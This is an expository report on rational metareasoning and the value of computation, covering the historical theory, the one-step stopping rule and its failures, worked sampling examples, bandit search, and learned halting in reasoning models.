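# Rational metareasoning and the value of computation as a benchmark for learned halting

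## What does it mean to decide how long to think?

Rational metareasoning is the theory of how much an agent should think before it acts. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. Thinking can improve a decision, but it takes time and effort, so an agent should keep thinking only while the expected improvement outweighs the additional time and effort. The idea developed in statistics and decision analysis in the 1950s and 1960s, and artificial intelligence researchers turned it into a working method in the 1980s. It is relevant to current AI because many systems now learn during training to think longer on some problems than on others, without anyone writing the rule by hand.

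A chess player with her clock running has to decide how long to think. Suppose she thinks a knight move wins 60% of the time and a rook sacrifice wins 50%, so if she had to move now, she would move the knight. Five minutes of analysis would show her whether the sacrifice is strong or weak. She thinks there is one chance in four that it is strong and wins 80% of the time, and three chances in four that it is weak and wins only 40%. She would play the sacrifice if it proved strong and move the knight otherwise, which would raise her chance of winning from 60% to 65% on average. But the analysis would also use five minutes that she may need later. If losing that time lowers her chance of winning by less than five percentage points, she should analyse the sacrifice. Otherwise she should move the knight at once.

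She gains from the analysis only if it changes her move. If it could at best raise her estimate for the sacrifice to 58%, she would learn something about the position but still move the knight, and the five minutes would be wasted. Uncertainty is a reason to keep thinking only if more thought could resolve it in favour of a different choice.

This example illustrates most of the theory's vocabulary. *Utility* measures how good an outcome is for the agent, here 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. *Expected* utility, or expected value, is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The player's *belief state* is what she believes about the worth of her moves, given her analysis so far. A *computation* is one unit of internal work that can change what she would choose, and its cost is whatever she gives up to do it. The *value of computation* is the expected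 gain in decision quality from a computation and the best continuation after it, minus their cost. The continuation matters because after five minutes of analysis she may want five more. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do in every belief state she might reach, and *halting* means that she stops thinking and moves.

### Choosing a move and choosing what to compute

The player is making two decisions, one about the board and one about her own thinking. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), a paper on how programs should choose which possible futures to simulate, calls the first the object-level problem and the second the metalevel decision problem. Classical game programs gave the second little attention. They searched lines of play in a fixed order down to a depth limit and used pruning rules to skip irrelevant branches. Hay and colleagues point out that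 this often wastes effort on unpromising lines and on lines so predictable that searching them deeper will hardly change the choice of move.

A bad step has very different consequences in the two problems. A player who leaves her queen undefended on the board may lose it, whereas a player who imagines doing so loses only a few seconds. Hay and colleagues note that the resources a simulation uses usually don't depend on how good the simulated action is. So it can make sense to spend most of one's thought on an option that currently looks worse, like the rook sacrifice, if thought might show it to be better. This reasoning doesn't apply to real trial and error, where each trial of a bad option does harm.

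Delay can also have consequences much worse than lost time. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) gives the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure, and an automated physician's assistant has to recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. Using a ventilator unnecessarily could mean a high risk of death from an illness such as pneumonia and a long hospital stay, since patients with severe lung disease can be slow to wean off the machine. If she is in failure and nobody treats her, she faces a high risk of cardiac arrest. The utilities assigned to the four possible outcomes (ventilator or not, failure or not) determine the probability of failure above which the ventilator is the better choice.

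That probability is hard to compute because the program has to derive it from a large network of medical facts, and exact calculation in such networks can take time that grows exponentially with their size. Horvitz and colleagues therefore assume a method that starts with a rough estimate and tightens it as it runs. Meanwhile, if the patient is in failure, the benefit of treating her shrinks until treatment is no better than no treatment, and the threshold for recommending the ventilator shifts accordingly.

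The program is uncertain about the result its own calculation would give if it ran to the end, and its belief state is a probability distribution over that result. It already has the symptoms, and no new information arrives from the patient while it calculates. If it must recommend something now, it should base the recommendation on the mean of the distribution. Further computation is worthwhile if it might move that mean across the treatment threshold while treatment can still help.

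### From Simon to Russell and Wefald

Metareasoning amends expected utility theory, according to which a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory an axiomatic basis in 1944. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as though it had assigned a number to every outcome and maximized the expected value. These conditions concern which option the agent prefers and leave out the work of figuring that out.

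Herbert Simon thought the picture needed drastic revision. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he saw no evidence that people perform such calculations, or could, in choices of any complexity. He suggested that they search until something is good enough. A man selling his house may regard $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. A chess player may look for a clearly winning line without checking whether a better one exists. Simon tried this on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, would allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations, but his procedure left fewer than 100 to examine.

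Simon called the standard for "good enough" the aspiration level. In 1956 he named the strategy satisficing, from "satisfy" and "suffice", and the label "bounded rationality" followed in 1957. A satisficer stops at the first option or answer that reaches its aspiration level, while a maximizer picks the option with the highest expected utility, measured here after subtracting the utility lost by thinking.

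Simon considered something close to metareasoning and set it aside. If an organism could measure the cost of searching in the same units as the payoff, he wrote, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. But he objected that organisms generally do not know these costs. Even someone selling a house would need almost complete information about the likely offers on every later day to set the best acceptance price for each day. On Simon's account, a real seller starts high, watches the offers come in and adjusts. This is still a serious objection to using the optimum to describe how anyone decides, though it is a weaker objection to using it as a benchmark.

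The British statistician I. J. Good instead kept expected utility as the standard but also considered the work of applying it. In a 1952 paper, he observed that following the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, which real agents have an interest in keeping down. The literature credits him with distinguishing Type I rationality, which is reasoning consistent with the axioms of decision theory however much time and effort it takes, from Type II rationality, which takes that time and effort into account. Horvitz and colleagues trace both terms to the 1952 paper, while Hay and colleagues place "Type II rationality" after 1968. The idea itself seems to date back to 1952.

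The two accounts also set different standards for the agent. Horvitz and colleagues count behaviour as Type II if it takes the costs of reasoning into account, while Hay and colleagues require a Type II agent to solve the metalevel decision problem optimally before it acts. Anyone who plays faster in time trouble meets the first standard, but probably no one meets the second outside very simple problems. Still, only the second can serve as a benchmark, because only it specifies when the agent should have stopped.

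In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for the cost of thinking. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, someone has to bet on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows logically from things the person already knows, and the theory requires beliefs to respect all such consequences. The person would therefore have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage was inclined to believe that trying to improve the theory in this way would end in paradox, though he could not prove it.

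The practical tools came from decision analysis, which advises people on large one-off decisions. Ronald Howard's information value theory (1966) defined the value of a piece of information as how much it can be expected to improve the decision that follows. James Matheson (1968) applied the concept to the analysis itself, so that an analyst could ask whether further work on a problem would be worth the effort. In the same year, Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search this way. By the end of the 1960s, the central idea had been published, but there were few working methods for applying it.

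That changed in the 1980s, when AI researchers wanted programs to advise on matters such as medicine, where full probabilistic analysis was often too slow. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz complained that most research on limited resources had sought simple satisficing methods, and that these might fall far short of what a more careful analysis could achieve, especially when the stakes were high. He split the value of running a program into the worth of the decision it supports and the disutility of the computing. That disutility included delay and, for example, a physician's inability to understand the reasons for the program's recommendations.

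Horvitz argued that when time is short, a crude rule of thumb may have a higher expected value than the complete calculation, and that a devout Bayesian (someone who holds that beliefs should follow the rules of probability) ought then to prefer it. This preserves much of Simon's view, since a quick, approximate method can still be the better choice. But Horvitz justified that choice by weighing each method's benefits against its drawbacks, which Simon thought organisms were in no position to do.

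Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy (1988) studied agents whose procedures give better answers the longer they run, and asked how such an agent should divide its time among those procedures. In work published between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action and explicitly modeled its possible results. In their formulation, an agent chooses each computation based on the results of earlier ones, and stops thinking when it acts in the world. They used this formulation to control the search of a program that plays the board game Othello, and Hay and colleagues call the results encouraging. Most later work on the value of computation starts from the same formulation.

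### Systems that learn when to stop

In all these programs, a person wrote down the costs and benefits and the rule for stopping. By contrast, most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple arithmetic. Its many adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine which output it gives for each input. Training sets the parameters automatically. A training program feeds the network an example, scores the output, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, then repeats the process many times.

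Reinforcement learning trains a network without example answers to copy. Each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The developers choose the formula for the score or reward, called the training objective, but they don't directly choose the resulting behaviour.

A language model is a neural network that works on text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the usual design, each new token takes one pass through the network's layers, so such a model does more work on a hard problem mainly by writing more tokens before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to do this, largely by reinforcement learning. These models write out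 intermediate reasoning, which can run to many thousands of tokens, then produce a token that closes the reasoning and give their answer. Other networks vary how much they compute without writing anything. A looped model, for example, applies the same block of layers repeatedly and halts by leaving the loop.

A *halting policy* is a rule for deciding after each computation whether to continue or to stop and act. This report calls it *learned halting* when training sets the policy's parameters. The chess player's situation translates reasonably well to a neural network. A computation is a stretch of reasoning text or one more pass through the loop, the cost is time, electricity and money, and the quality of the decision is usually the probability that the answer is right. The belief state is harder to identify, because no programmer gave the network an estimate of what another hundred tokens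 would be worth or how much they would cost. Training may have produced something that functions as such an estimate, or it may equally have produced something much cruder, such as a tendency to stop once the text resembles a finished solution, or to write about as much as earned a reward on similar problems.

From the outside, though, a researcher can measure how much further thinking would have improved a system's answers, set a penalty for each token of thinking, and check whether the system stops near the point where the gain no longer outweighs the penalty. A system that did so across many problems and penalties would be behaving, in this respect, like a maximizer that takes the penalty into account. If a system stops too early or too late, it is harder to tell whether it is maximizing anything. It may maximize nothing and stop out of habit, its training may have penalized tokens differently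 than the researcher assumed, or it may be poor at judging when more thought would help.

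## How is the value of a computation defined, and when should an agent stop?

Russell and Wefald measured the value of a computation by comparing the action an agent would take now with the one it would choose after thinking further. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999) summarizes the part of their 1991 book that introduces the formula. Let α be the current favourite action and α<sub>S</sub> the favourite after a computation S. The benefit of S is the utility of α<sub>S</sub> minus the utility of α, and the value of S is this benefit minus the utility lost to the time S takes. The agent doesn't know in advance how the computation will turn out, so it uses the expected benefit. For the chess player analysing a rook sacrifice, the expected benefit was five percentage points.

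This version assumes that she moves as soon as the analysis ends. The full definition also counts the benefit of the best later computations, so *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) subtracts the cost of the whole optimal sequence. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) words the definition differently and subtracts only the cost of the first computation. The two versions agree if the benefit of continuing is already net of its cost. If it isn't, the 2021 formula leaves out the cost of every later computation, and an agent that followed it would think for too long.

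Russell and Wefald also assumed that the cost depends only on how long the agent thinks, whichever action it then takes. This fits a chess clock fairly well but not the patient in intensive care, where delay reduces the benefit of using the ventilator and has much less effect on what happens without it. In the mathematics below, every computation has the same fixed cost, *c*, which is a still simpler assumption.

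### The metalevel decision problem

Hay and colleagues turned the definition into a problem that one can solve exactly, at least in small cases. The agent has several options, each with an unknown utility, and a stock of computations whose results are evidence about those utilities. Hay and colleagues model its thinking as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. In such a process, an agent in some state picks an action, receives a reward or pays a cost, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. For thinking, the pieces are:

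- The state *s* is the list of results from all computations so far. It determines the belief state, including μ<sub>i</sub>(*s*), the expected utility of each option *i* given those results.
- In each state, the agent either performs one of the available computations or stops.
- A computation costs *c* and adds its result to the list. The probability of each result is the one that the agent's own beliefs assign to it.
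- Stopping ends the process and pays *U*(*s*), the highest of the current expected utilities μ<sub>i</sub>(*s*).

The payoff for stopping is the value the agent expects from its best option, not the option's actual outcome. Callaway and colleagues point out that the two are equal on average if the agent's model of the world is unbiased. If the model is biased, the solution gives the best time to stop according to that model, which may actually be a bad time.

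A policy's value follows directly from these rules. If a policy π starts in state *s*, performs *N* computations and stops in state *S*<sub>N</sub>, its value is

*V*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) = E[ *U*(*S*<sub>N</sub>) − *cN* ],

where E stands for the expected value. This is the quality of the final decision minus *c* times the number of computations. *N* is usually random, because a good policy thinks longer when the early results are inconclusive.

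The best achievable value, *V*(*s*), satisfies a recursion. The agent can take *U*(*s*) now, or it can pay *c* for the best available computation *x* and find itself in a new state *s*′, where it faces the same choice again:

*V*(*s*) = max { *U*(*s*), max<sub>x</sub> ( E[*V*(*s*′)] − *c* ) }.

The value of computation *x* is the difference between these two alternatives:

VOC(*x*, *s*) = E[*V*(*s*′)] − *c* − *U*(*s*).

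Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, uses an equivalent recursion written in terms of losses to derive that stopping is optimal exactly when no available computation has a positive value. Otherwise, the agent should perform the computation with the highest value and then check again. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, describes the same loop for a game program, which keeps taking the step with the highest expected net value until no step has a positive one, and then plays the move that looks best.

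Without the cost, an agent would have no reason to stop. Tuisov proves that a computation with no cost never lowers the expected quality of a decision, since the agent can ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. So a chess player who has ten minutes for a single move and no other use for them should think for all ten, and she only has to decide what to think about. Tuisov treats this fixed-budget case separately from the case in which every computation has a cost. Only in the second case can it be worth stopping while some of the budget remains.

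### A worked example

Callaway and colleagues use a prediction task small enough to solve by hand. An agent predicts which of two things will happen, for example whether a stock will rise or fall, and receives +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The stock will rise with an unknown probability θ. Before predicting, the agent can draw samples, each of which points to "rise" with the same probability θ and to "fall" otherwise. Each sample reduces the agent's total reward by *c*.

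At the start, the agent regards every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, a belief written as Beta(1,1). Each sample adds one to the first number if it points to "rise" and to the second if it points to "fall", so after two rises and a fall the belief state is (3,2). In state (*a*, *b*), the agent's probability that the stock will rise is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If it stops, it predicts the outcome with the larger number, and its expected payoff is |*a* − *b*|/(*a* + *b*).

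| Samples so far | Belief state | Probability of being right | Payoff for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1,1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| one rise | (2,1) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| two rises | (3,1) | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| one rise, one fall | (2,2) | 1/2 | 0 |
| two rises, one fall | (3,2) | 3/5 | 1/5 |

The payoffs are the same if "rise" and "fall" are exchanged. The first sample takes the agent from (1,1) to either (2,1) or (1,2), and either way the payoff rises from 0 to 1/3. The sample is therefore worth taking if the penalty for it is below 1/3.

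Suppose the first sample was a rise, so the agent is at (2,1) and can take one more sample. With probability 2/3 the next sample is another rise, and the payoff for stopping goes up to 1/2. With probability 1/3 it is a fall, the evidence is level at (2,2), and the payoff drops to 0. The average payoff is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, the same as for stopping now, so the sample adds nothing on average and costs *c*. An agent that follows the one-step rule, which treats each further computation as if it were the last, therefore stops at (2,1).

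Now consider a slightly longer plan: sample again, and sample once more only if the evidence is then level. If the next sample is a rise, the agent stops with 1/2, as before. If it is a fall, the agent pays for another sample, which breaks the tie one way or the other and leaves it with a payoff of 1/5 in place of 0. This happens a third of the time, so the plan adds 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15 to the expected payoff. The agent always pays for one sample and pays for a second a third of the time, so the expected cost is 4*c*/3. The net gain over stopping at (2,1) is

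1/15 − 4*c*/3,

which is positive whenever *c* is below 0.05. At *c* = 0.02 it is 0.04.

Backward induction finds the optimal policy, which improves even on this plan. It starts from states with so many samples that another can't be worth 0.02, and applies the recursion backwards to (1,1). At *c* = 0.02, the optimal policy samples until one outcome leads by two, but after 13 samples it stops with a lead of one. It draws about 3.1 samples on average, predicts correctly 71% of the time and nets 0.366. The one-step rule draws a single sample, predicts correctly 67% of the time and nets 0.313, about a seventh less.

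The one-step rule does worse relative to the optimal policy as the cost per sample decreases. The second sample, considered alone, has an expected gain of exactly zero, so the rule stops after one sample even at a cost of a millionth, and its payoff can never exceed 1/3. The optimal policy draws more samples as the cost falls, and its payoff approaches 1/2, the expected payoff of an agent that knew θ. Callaway and colleagues trained an approximate policy on this task that earned between 7% and 36% more than the one-step rule at every cost where more than one sample was worthwhile.

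### Why the one-step rule stops too early

An agent with coherent beliefs can't expect a sample to move its estimates in a particular direction. If it could, it should have moved them already. A sample therefore adds value only through results that would change the agent's choice. No single result does that from (2,1), because even a fall only produces a tie, where "rise" is still as good a prediction as "fall". Two falls in a row would make "fall" the better prediction. The next sample is valuable because it helps the agent decide whether to take another, and the one-step rule excludes this part of its value by definition.

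Economists have found the same effect in the value of information. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) revisits a 1984 result by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed that the value of information need not have diminishing returns. When an agent has a finite number of actions, each action is the best one over a whole region of possible beliefs. If the agent's belief starts inside a region, a small amount of information leaves it there, so the agent acts as it would have anyway and the information is worth nothing. More of the same information may move the belief into another region, where a different action is best.

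Callaway and colleagues give a more practical example, in which an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She can simulate the damage to each city, but the simulations are noisy and time is short. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado then hits is a very serious mistake. One reassuring simulation may not be enough to justify leaving people in place, but two or three might be. A manager who used the one-step rule would order the evacuation without running any simulations, because each one looks useless on its own.

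The effect gets stronger in programs that choose between many options by random simulation. Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, note that a single simulated game often can't change which move looks best, because its result lies between a loss and a win and the program averages it with many others. The one-step value of every simulation is then zero. Hay and colleagues saw this in an experiment with 25 options, each with an unknown chance of success. As they lowered the penalty per sample, most policies improved steadily, but the one-step rule soon stopped improving because it kept reaching a point where no single sample could change the final choice.

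Returns that don't diminish have odd consequences besides early stopping. *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) studies how to divide a fixed number of measurements among several alternatives. When many alternatives look identical at the start, it is often better to ignore some of them completely than to measure them all equally. A few measurements on each would change nothing, while the same total concentrated on a smaller group might reveal a clear winner.

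Changing the rule to reward computations for the uncertainty they remove would give credit to another sample from (2,1), which does teach the agent something about θ, but Tuisov shows that this measure is right only for a particular kind of decision. If the agent had to announce a probability, and its penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, the information in a sample would exactly equal its one-step value. When the agent must choose the best of several actions, the two can differ greatly. Tuisov constructs problems in which the most informative computation has an arbitrarily small fraction of the decision value of the best one. Finding out which of two nearly equal options is slightly better may provide a lot of information but barely improve the decision.

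Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) calls the single-step assumption "untenable in general" but reports that an Othello program built on it soundly beat a standard search program that scored positions the same way. Russell's improved version won six games out of eight against a standard search six moves deep, and it examined about 76,000 positions to the opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, but the difference in search effort is very large. Russell also adjusted the assumed cost of time until the program played at least as well as its opponent, which probably helped. A lower assumed cost makes the program search longer, which can partly offset the one-step rule's tendency to stop too early in positions where the one-step gain is small but positive. It can't help at (2,1), where that gain is zero.

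### When the one-step rule gets it right

If the one-step rule continues, the optimal policy continues too. Hay and colleagues prove this for metalevel decision problems in general, and the reason is simple. "Compute once more and then stop" is one of the plans open to the agent. If it beats stopping now, then stopping now can't be optimal. The one-step rule therefore only ever errs in one direction when it decides whether to go on. It may stop too early, and it never thinks for too long. (It can still pick the wrong computation to perform.)

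Hay and colleagues prove that stopping now is optimal if the one-step rule would stop now and in every state that the agent could reach by computing further. The last computation in any plan for continuing would take place in a state where a single further computation isn't worthwhile, so the plan would do at least as well without it. The same is then true of the computation before it, and so on back to the present. The condition fails at (2,1) because the next sample may lead to (2,2), where one more sample gains 1/5 and the rule would start sampling again.

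In the prediction task, a sample taken at a tie after *k* samples gains 1/(*k* + 3), and a sample taken in any other state gains nothing by itself. At *c* = 0.02, the one-step rule therefore stops in every state from the 47th sample onwards, and the optimal policy must stop by then too. This limit is loose, since the optimal policy never draws more than 13 samples. But finding it requires looking only one step ahead, and it reduces the problem from infinitely many states to a modest number, which backward induction can solve.

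Both results have older counterparts in the mathematics of optimal stopping, which covers questions such as when to stop inspecting a batch of goods. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, defines a problem as monotone if the one-step rule, once it calls for stopping, calls for it at every later stage, whatever happens. In a monotone problem with a limited number of stages, the one-step rule is optimal. The usual reason a problem is monotone is diminishing returns. If each computation improves the decision by less than the one before, then once a computation isn't worth doing, no later one will be. Estimating an average is a typical example when the estimate's reliability depends only on the number of measurements, because each new measurement then reduces the expected error by less than the last.

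The condition is easiest to see when the agent knows in advance how good its decision would be at each depth of thought. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper about networks that vary how much they compute, gives a recursion for this case, in which the value of being at some depth is the larger of the payoff for stopping there and the value of being one step deeper minus *c*. Suppose that an answer has a 60% chance of being right now, still 60% after another step, and 75% after two, and that each step deducts five points. The one-step rule would stop immediately because the next step gains nothing, even though two steps would gain 15 points for a deduction of ten. If the gains came in the opposite order, 15 points and then nothing, the rule would correctly take the first step and then stop.

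Looking two steps ahead doesn't solve the problem in general either. In an example from the textbook chapter, an agent estimates how often a rare event occurs and pays a small fee for each observation. With the chapter's numbers, an agent that looks one or two steps ahead guesses without observing anything. It would do slightly better to make one observation, and then 40 more if the event occurs in the first. Looking three steps ahead would be enough here to justify the first observation.

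Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy. For each option, it calculates the value of any number of further computations about that option alone, as if the agent could never think about the others again. It then chooses the most promising computation. The policy can therefore account for the benefit of a long run of samples, while the effort of computing it grows only in proportion to the number of options. In the experiment with 25 options, it clearly outperformed every other policy they tried. However, it requires that each computation concern only one option, and the definition of the value of computation leaves out the computing needed to find the policy.

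### How many computations can an optimal policy perform?

There is a general limit on the average. Because the agent could always stop at once, the optimal policy must gain at least as much in expected decision quality as it expects to spend on computing. And it can't gain more than it would from learning everything, an amount that Howard called the value of perfect information. Dividing by the cost of a computation gives the limit that Hay and colleagues prove:

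expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information / *c*.

In the prediction task, knowing θ would raise the expected payoff from 0 to 1/2. At *c* = 0.02, the limit is therefore 25 samples. The true average is 3.1, so the limit is mainly useful as a guarantee. The limit also shows that a policy with an infinite expected number of computations has an infinitely negative value, so Hay and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy stops with probability one.

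Hay and colleagues show that no similar limit holds on every single run, because a sensible agent can sometimes spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Their example has two options. The first succeeds with a known probability of 1/2. The second succeeds with probability 1/3 or 2/3, which the agent considers equally likely. Each simulation of the second option succeeds or fails with the option's true probability.

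After some simulations, the odds that the second option is the better one are 2 to the power of (successes minus failures). Only the difference matters, so ten successes and ten failures leave the agent with the even odds it started with. At a suitably low cost, such as 0.005 per simulation, the optimal policy continues while the difference is −1, 0 or 1, and stops when it reaches 2 in either direction. From a tie, the next two simulations return the agent to a tie with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 (the paper prints 1/3). The chance that it is still undecided after 20 simulations is therefore 4/9 to the tenth power, or about 3 in 10,000. This chance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the number of simulations has no upper limit.

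The optimal policy here has no maximum number of simulations, but it runs 3.6 on average, and the probability that it never stops is zero. Similarly, tossing a fair coin until it lands heads takes two tosses on average and has no maximum. Hay and colleagues write that an optimal policy can "compute forever", which would be misleading if taken literally.

The policy sometimes runs more simulations than the decision is worth. Knowing the second option's true probability at the start would be worth 1/12, which equals the total cost of about 17 simulations. In roughly one run in 660, the agent performs 18 or more. Each time the agent returns to a tie, it has the same beliefs and prospects as at the start, and it can't recover the cost of earlier simulations. If simulating was right the first time, it is therefore still right. An agent that stopped because it had already run so many simulations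 would be committing the sunk-cost fallacy.

The result depends on every simulation being equally informative. The agent knows that the probability is either 1/3 or 2/3, so the hundredth simulation shifts the odds as much as the first. When any probability between 0 and 1 is possible, each new sample moves the estimate less than earlier ones did, and a tie after 40 samples is much stronger evidence that the options are close than a tie after two. Hay and colleagues prove an upper limit for a case of this kind. If one option has a known success rate λ, and the other's could be anything from 0 to 1, the optimal policy performs at most λ(1 − λ)/*c* − 3 computations. This is never more than 1/(4*c*) − 3, or 22 computations at a cost of 0.01. The proof uses the one-step rule as above. After *n* samples, the gain from one more is at most λ(1 − λ)/(*n* + 3), which eventually falls below *c* and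 stays there.

### Why bandit algorithms have no stopping point

When Hay and colleagues wrote, many game programs already used a different method to choose what to simulate. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program plays out many partly random continuations from the current position and keeps a tree of the results. In 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced UCT, an algorithm for choosing which line of play to simulate next, and it became the core of the successful Go program MoGo. UCT comes from the theory of multi-armed bandits, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to try machines to learn which are good, but every pull of a bad one costs money.

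UCT applies a bandit rule called UCB1 at each branch of the tree. For every option *i*, the rule computes a score,

average result of *i* + √( *k* log *n* / *n*<sub>i</sub> ),

where *n* is the total number of trials, *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number spent on option *i*, and *k* is a constant. It tries the option with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for options with few trials. One option always has the highest score, so the rule always names a next trial. Nothing in the formula represents the cost of the trial or the payoff for ending the search, and there is no score for stopping with which to compare the others. The bonus of a neglected option even grows with the total number of trials, so the rule goes back to every option again and again. For the gambler this makes sense, because each pull is a real bet with a real payout and there is no final choice to prepare for. A program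 that uses the rule to think needs some other limit, such as a fixed number of simulations per move.

The mismatch also affects which moves the program simulates. Regret is the difference between what an agent gets and what the best option would have given it. The gambler wants low cumulative regret, which adds up the losses over all pulls. A program that simulates moves should instead minimize simple regret, the loss from the one move it finally plays. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) also makes this distinction and notes that an algorithm judged by simple regret can spend simulations confirming that bad moves are bad. Tolpin and Shimony point out that once a program has found the best move, there is usually no benefit in simulating it further. UCB1 keeps simulating it because a gambler gains by continuing to play the best machine.

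According to the best mathematical guarantees that Tolpin and Shimony cite, simple regret falls much more slowly with the number of samples under UCB1 than when every option is sampled equally often. In experiments, however, UCB1 seems to do better than equal sampling. Tolpin and Shimony's own modified rules, which try the option that currently looks best less often at the first move of each simulation, had lower simple regret than the bandit rules in most of their tests.

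Hay and colleagues tried adding a stopping rule to the bandit rule UCB1 in their experiment with 25 options. Even with a good stopping rule, UCB1 did worse than the blinkered policy because it still chose the wrong things to sample. John Gittins proved that, in the standard bandit problem with independent machines and discounted future payouts, a gambler can play optimally by scoring each machine on its own record alone and always playing the one with the highest score. A deeper obstacle to using bandit rules for thinking is that no such score exists in general for choosing computations.

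Hay and colleagues demonstrate this with three options. Option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and option C has a known value. The agent can find out exactly what A or B is worth, but each look subtracts 0.2 from its final reward. If C is worth 0, the agent should look at A first, which gains 0.05 over stopping, compared with 0.0125 for starting with B. B has the highest expected value and even its lower value beats C, so the agent mainly needs to know whether A is better than B. If C is worth 1, the agent should look at B first, for a gain of 0.2 compared with 0.1375 for starting with A. B may now turn out to be worse than C, in which case the agent would no longer choose it. The value of C therefore determines whether the agent should look at A or B first, even though that value is already known and A and B are unchanged.

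To test the theory in a real game, Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a strong Go program. Their version used an estimate of the value of information to choose which first move to simulate, and used UCT for the deeper moves. It stopped when no further simulation had an estimated value above a fixed threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9×9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the UCT version. The advantage was greatest at intermediate budgets. With few simulations, stopping early led to badly chosen moves, and with very many, the saved ones added little later. The new version changed both what the program simulated and when it stopped, so the 64% doesn't measure the benefit of stopping alone. Hay and colleagues also had no independent way of knowing what a simulation was worth to the rest of the game, so they tried a range of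 thresholds and kept the one that won the most games.

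## Can an agent afford to work out whether more thinking is worthwhile?

The definition of the value of computation includes a penalty for thinking about the options, but not for working out whether that thinking is worthwhile. The chess player's clock runs while she estimates what five minutes of analysis would gain her. If the estimate takes four minutes, she might have done better to start analysing the sacrifice at once. She could decide beforehand how long to spend on the estimate, but that decision takes time too, and so does deciding how long to spend on it. Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, call this an infinite regress, in which each problem about how to think raises another that takes more computation to solve.

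Each level of the regress often takes more time than the one below it, and the regress would be harmless only if each level took a small fraction of that time. Russell and Subramanian (1995) note in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that the metalevel decision problem is often harder than the original decision. Tuisov writes that solving the recursion for the optimal policy is generally as hard as the original search.

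A planning task from Callaway and colleagues shows how quickly the difficulty grows. An agent has to choose a path down a branching tree with a hidden reward of +1 or −1 at every position, and it can uncover the rewards one at a time for a fee. A tree of height four has 31 positions and 16 paths, so finding the best path is trivial once all the rewards are visible. But an optimal policy for uncovering them needs a decision for every belief state. Each position can be hidden, +1 or −1, so there are 3<sup>31</sup>, or about 600 trillion, combinations. A tree of height three has 15 positions and about 14 million combinations. Callaway and colleagues computed the optimal policy for heights two and three but didn't attempt the larger trees, which would have taken well over six hours each.

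### How much harder is metareasoning than planning?

Lin and colleagues studied an agent that can either follow its current plan or pause to run its planning program for one more step. Their example is a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. Pausing uses power and brings the storm closer, so the rover has to weigh a better plan against the delay. The state of the problem combines the state of the world with the internal state of the planning program.

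They proved that solving the combined problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning program to the end, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's running time. In the proof, they run the planner until it finishes, record every internal state it passes through, pair each of these with each state of the world, and solve the resulting Markov decision process by standard methods. They also proved that the metareasoning problem is P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

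The theorem rules out exponential growth in metareasoning time in this setting, but metareasoning can still take far longer than planning. If the planner takes a million steps and the fixed power is two, metareasoning takes a trillion. The recipe also begins by solving the planning problem completely, and an agent that has done that no longer needs to know when to stop planning. A recipe without this step may exist, but Lin and colleagues point out that we can't assume so without knowing more about the planner. They also assume that the agent knows in advance what every step of its planner will do, which they consider unrealistic.

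The 600 trillion belief states are consistent with the theorem. The theorem's planner is a fixed program that runs its steps in a single order, so it has only as many internal states as steps. In the tree, the agent also chooses what to look at and can't foresee what it will find, so each additional hidden reward triples the number of belief states.

### Cheap estimates

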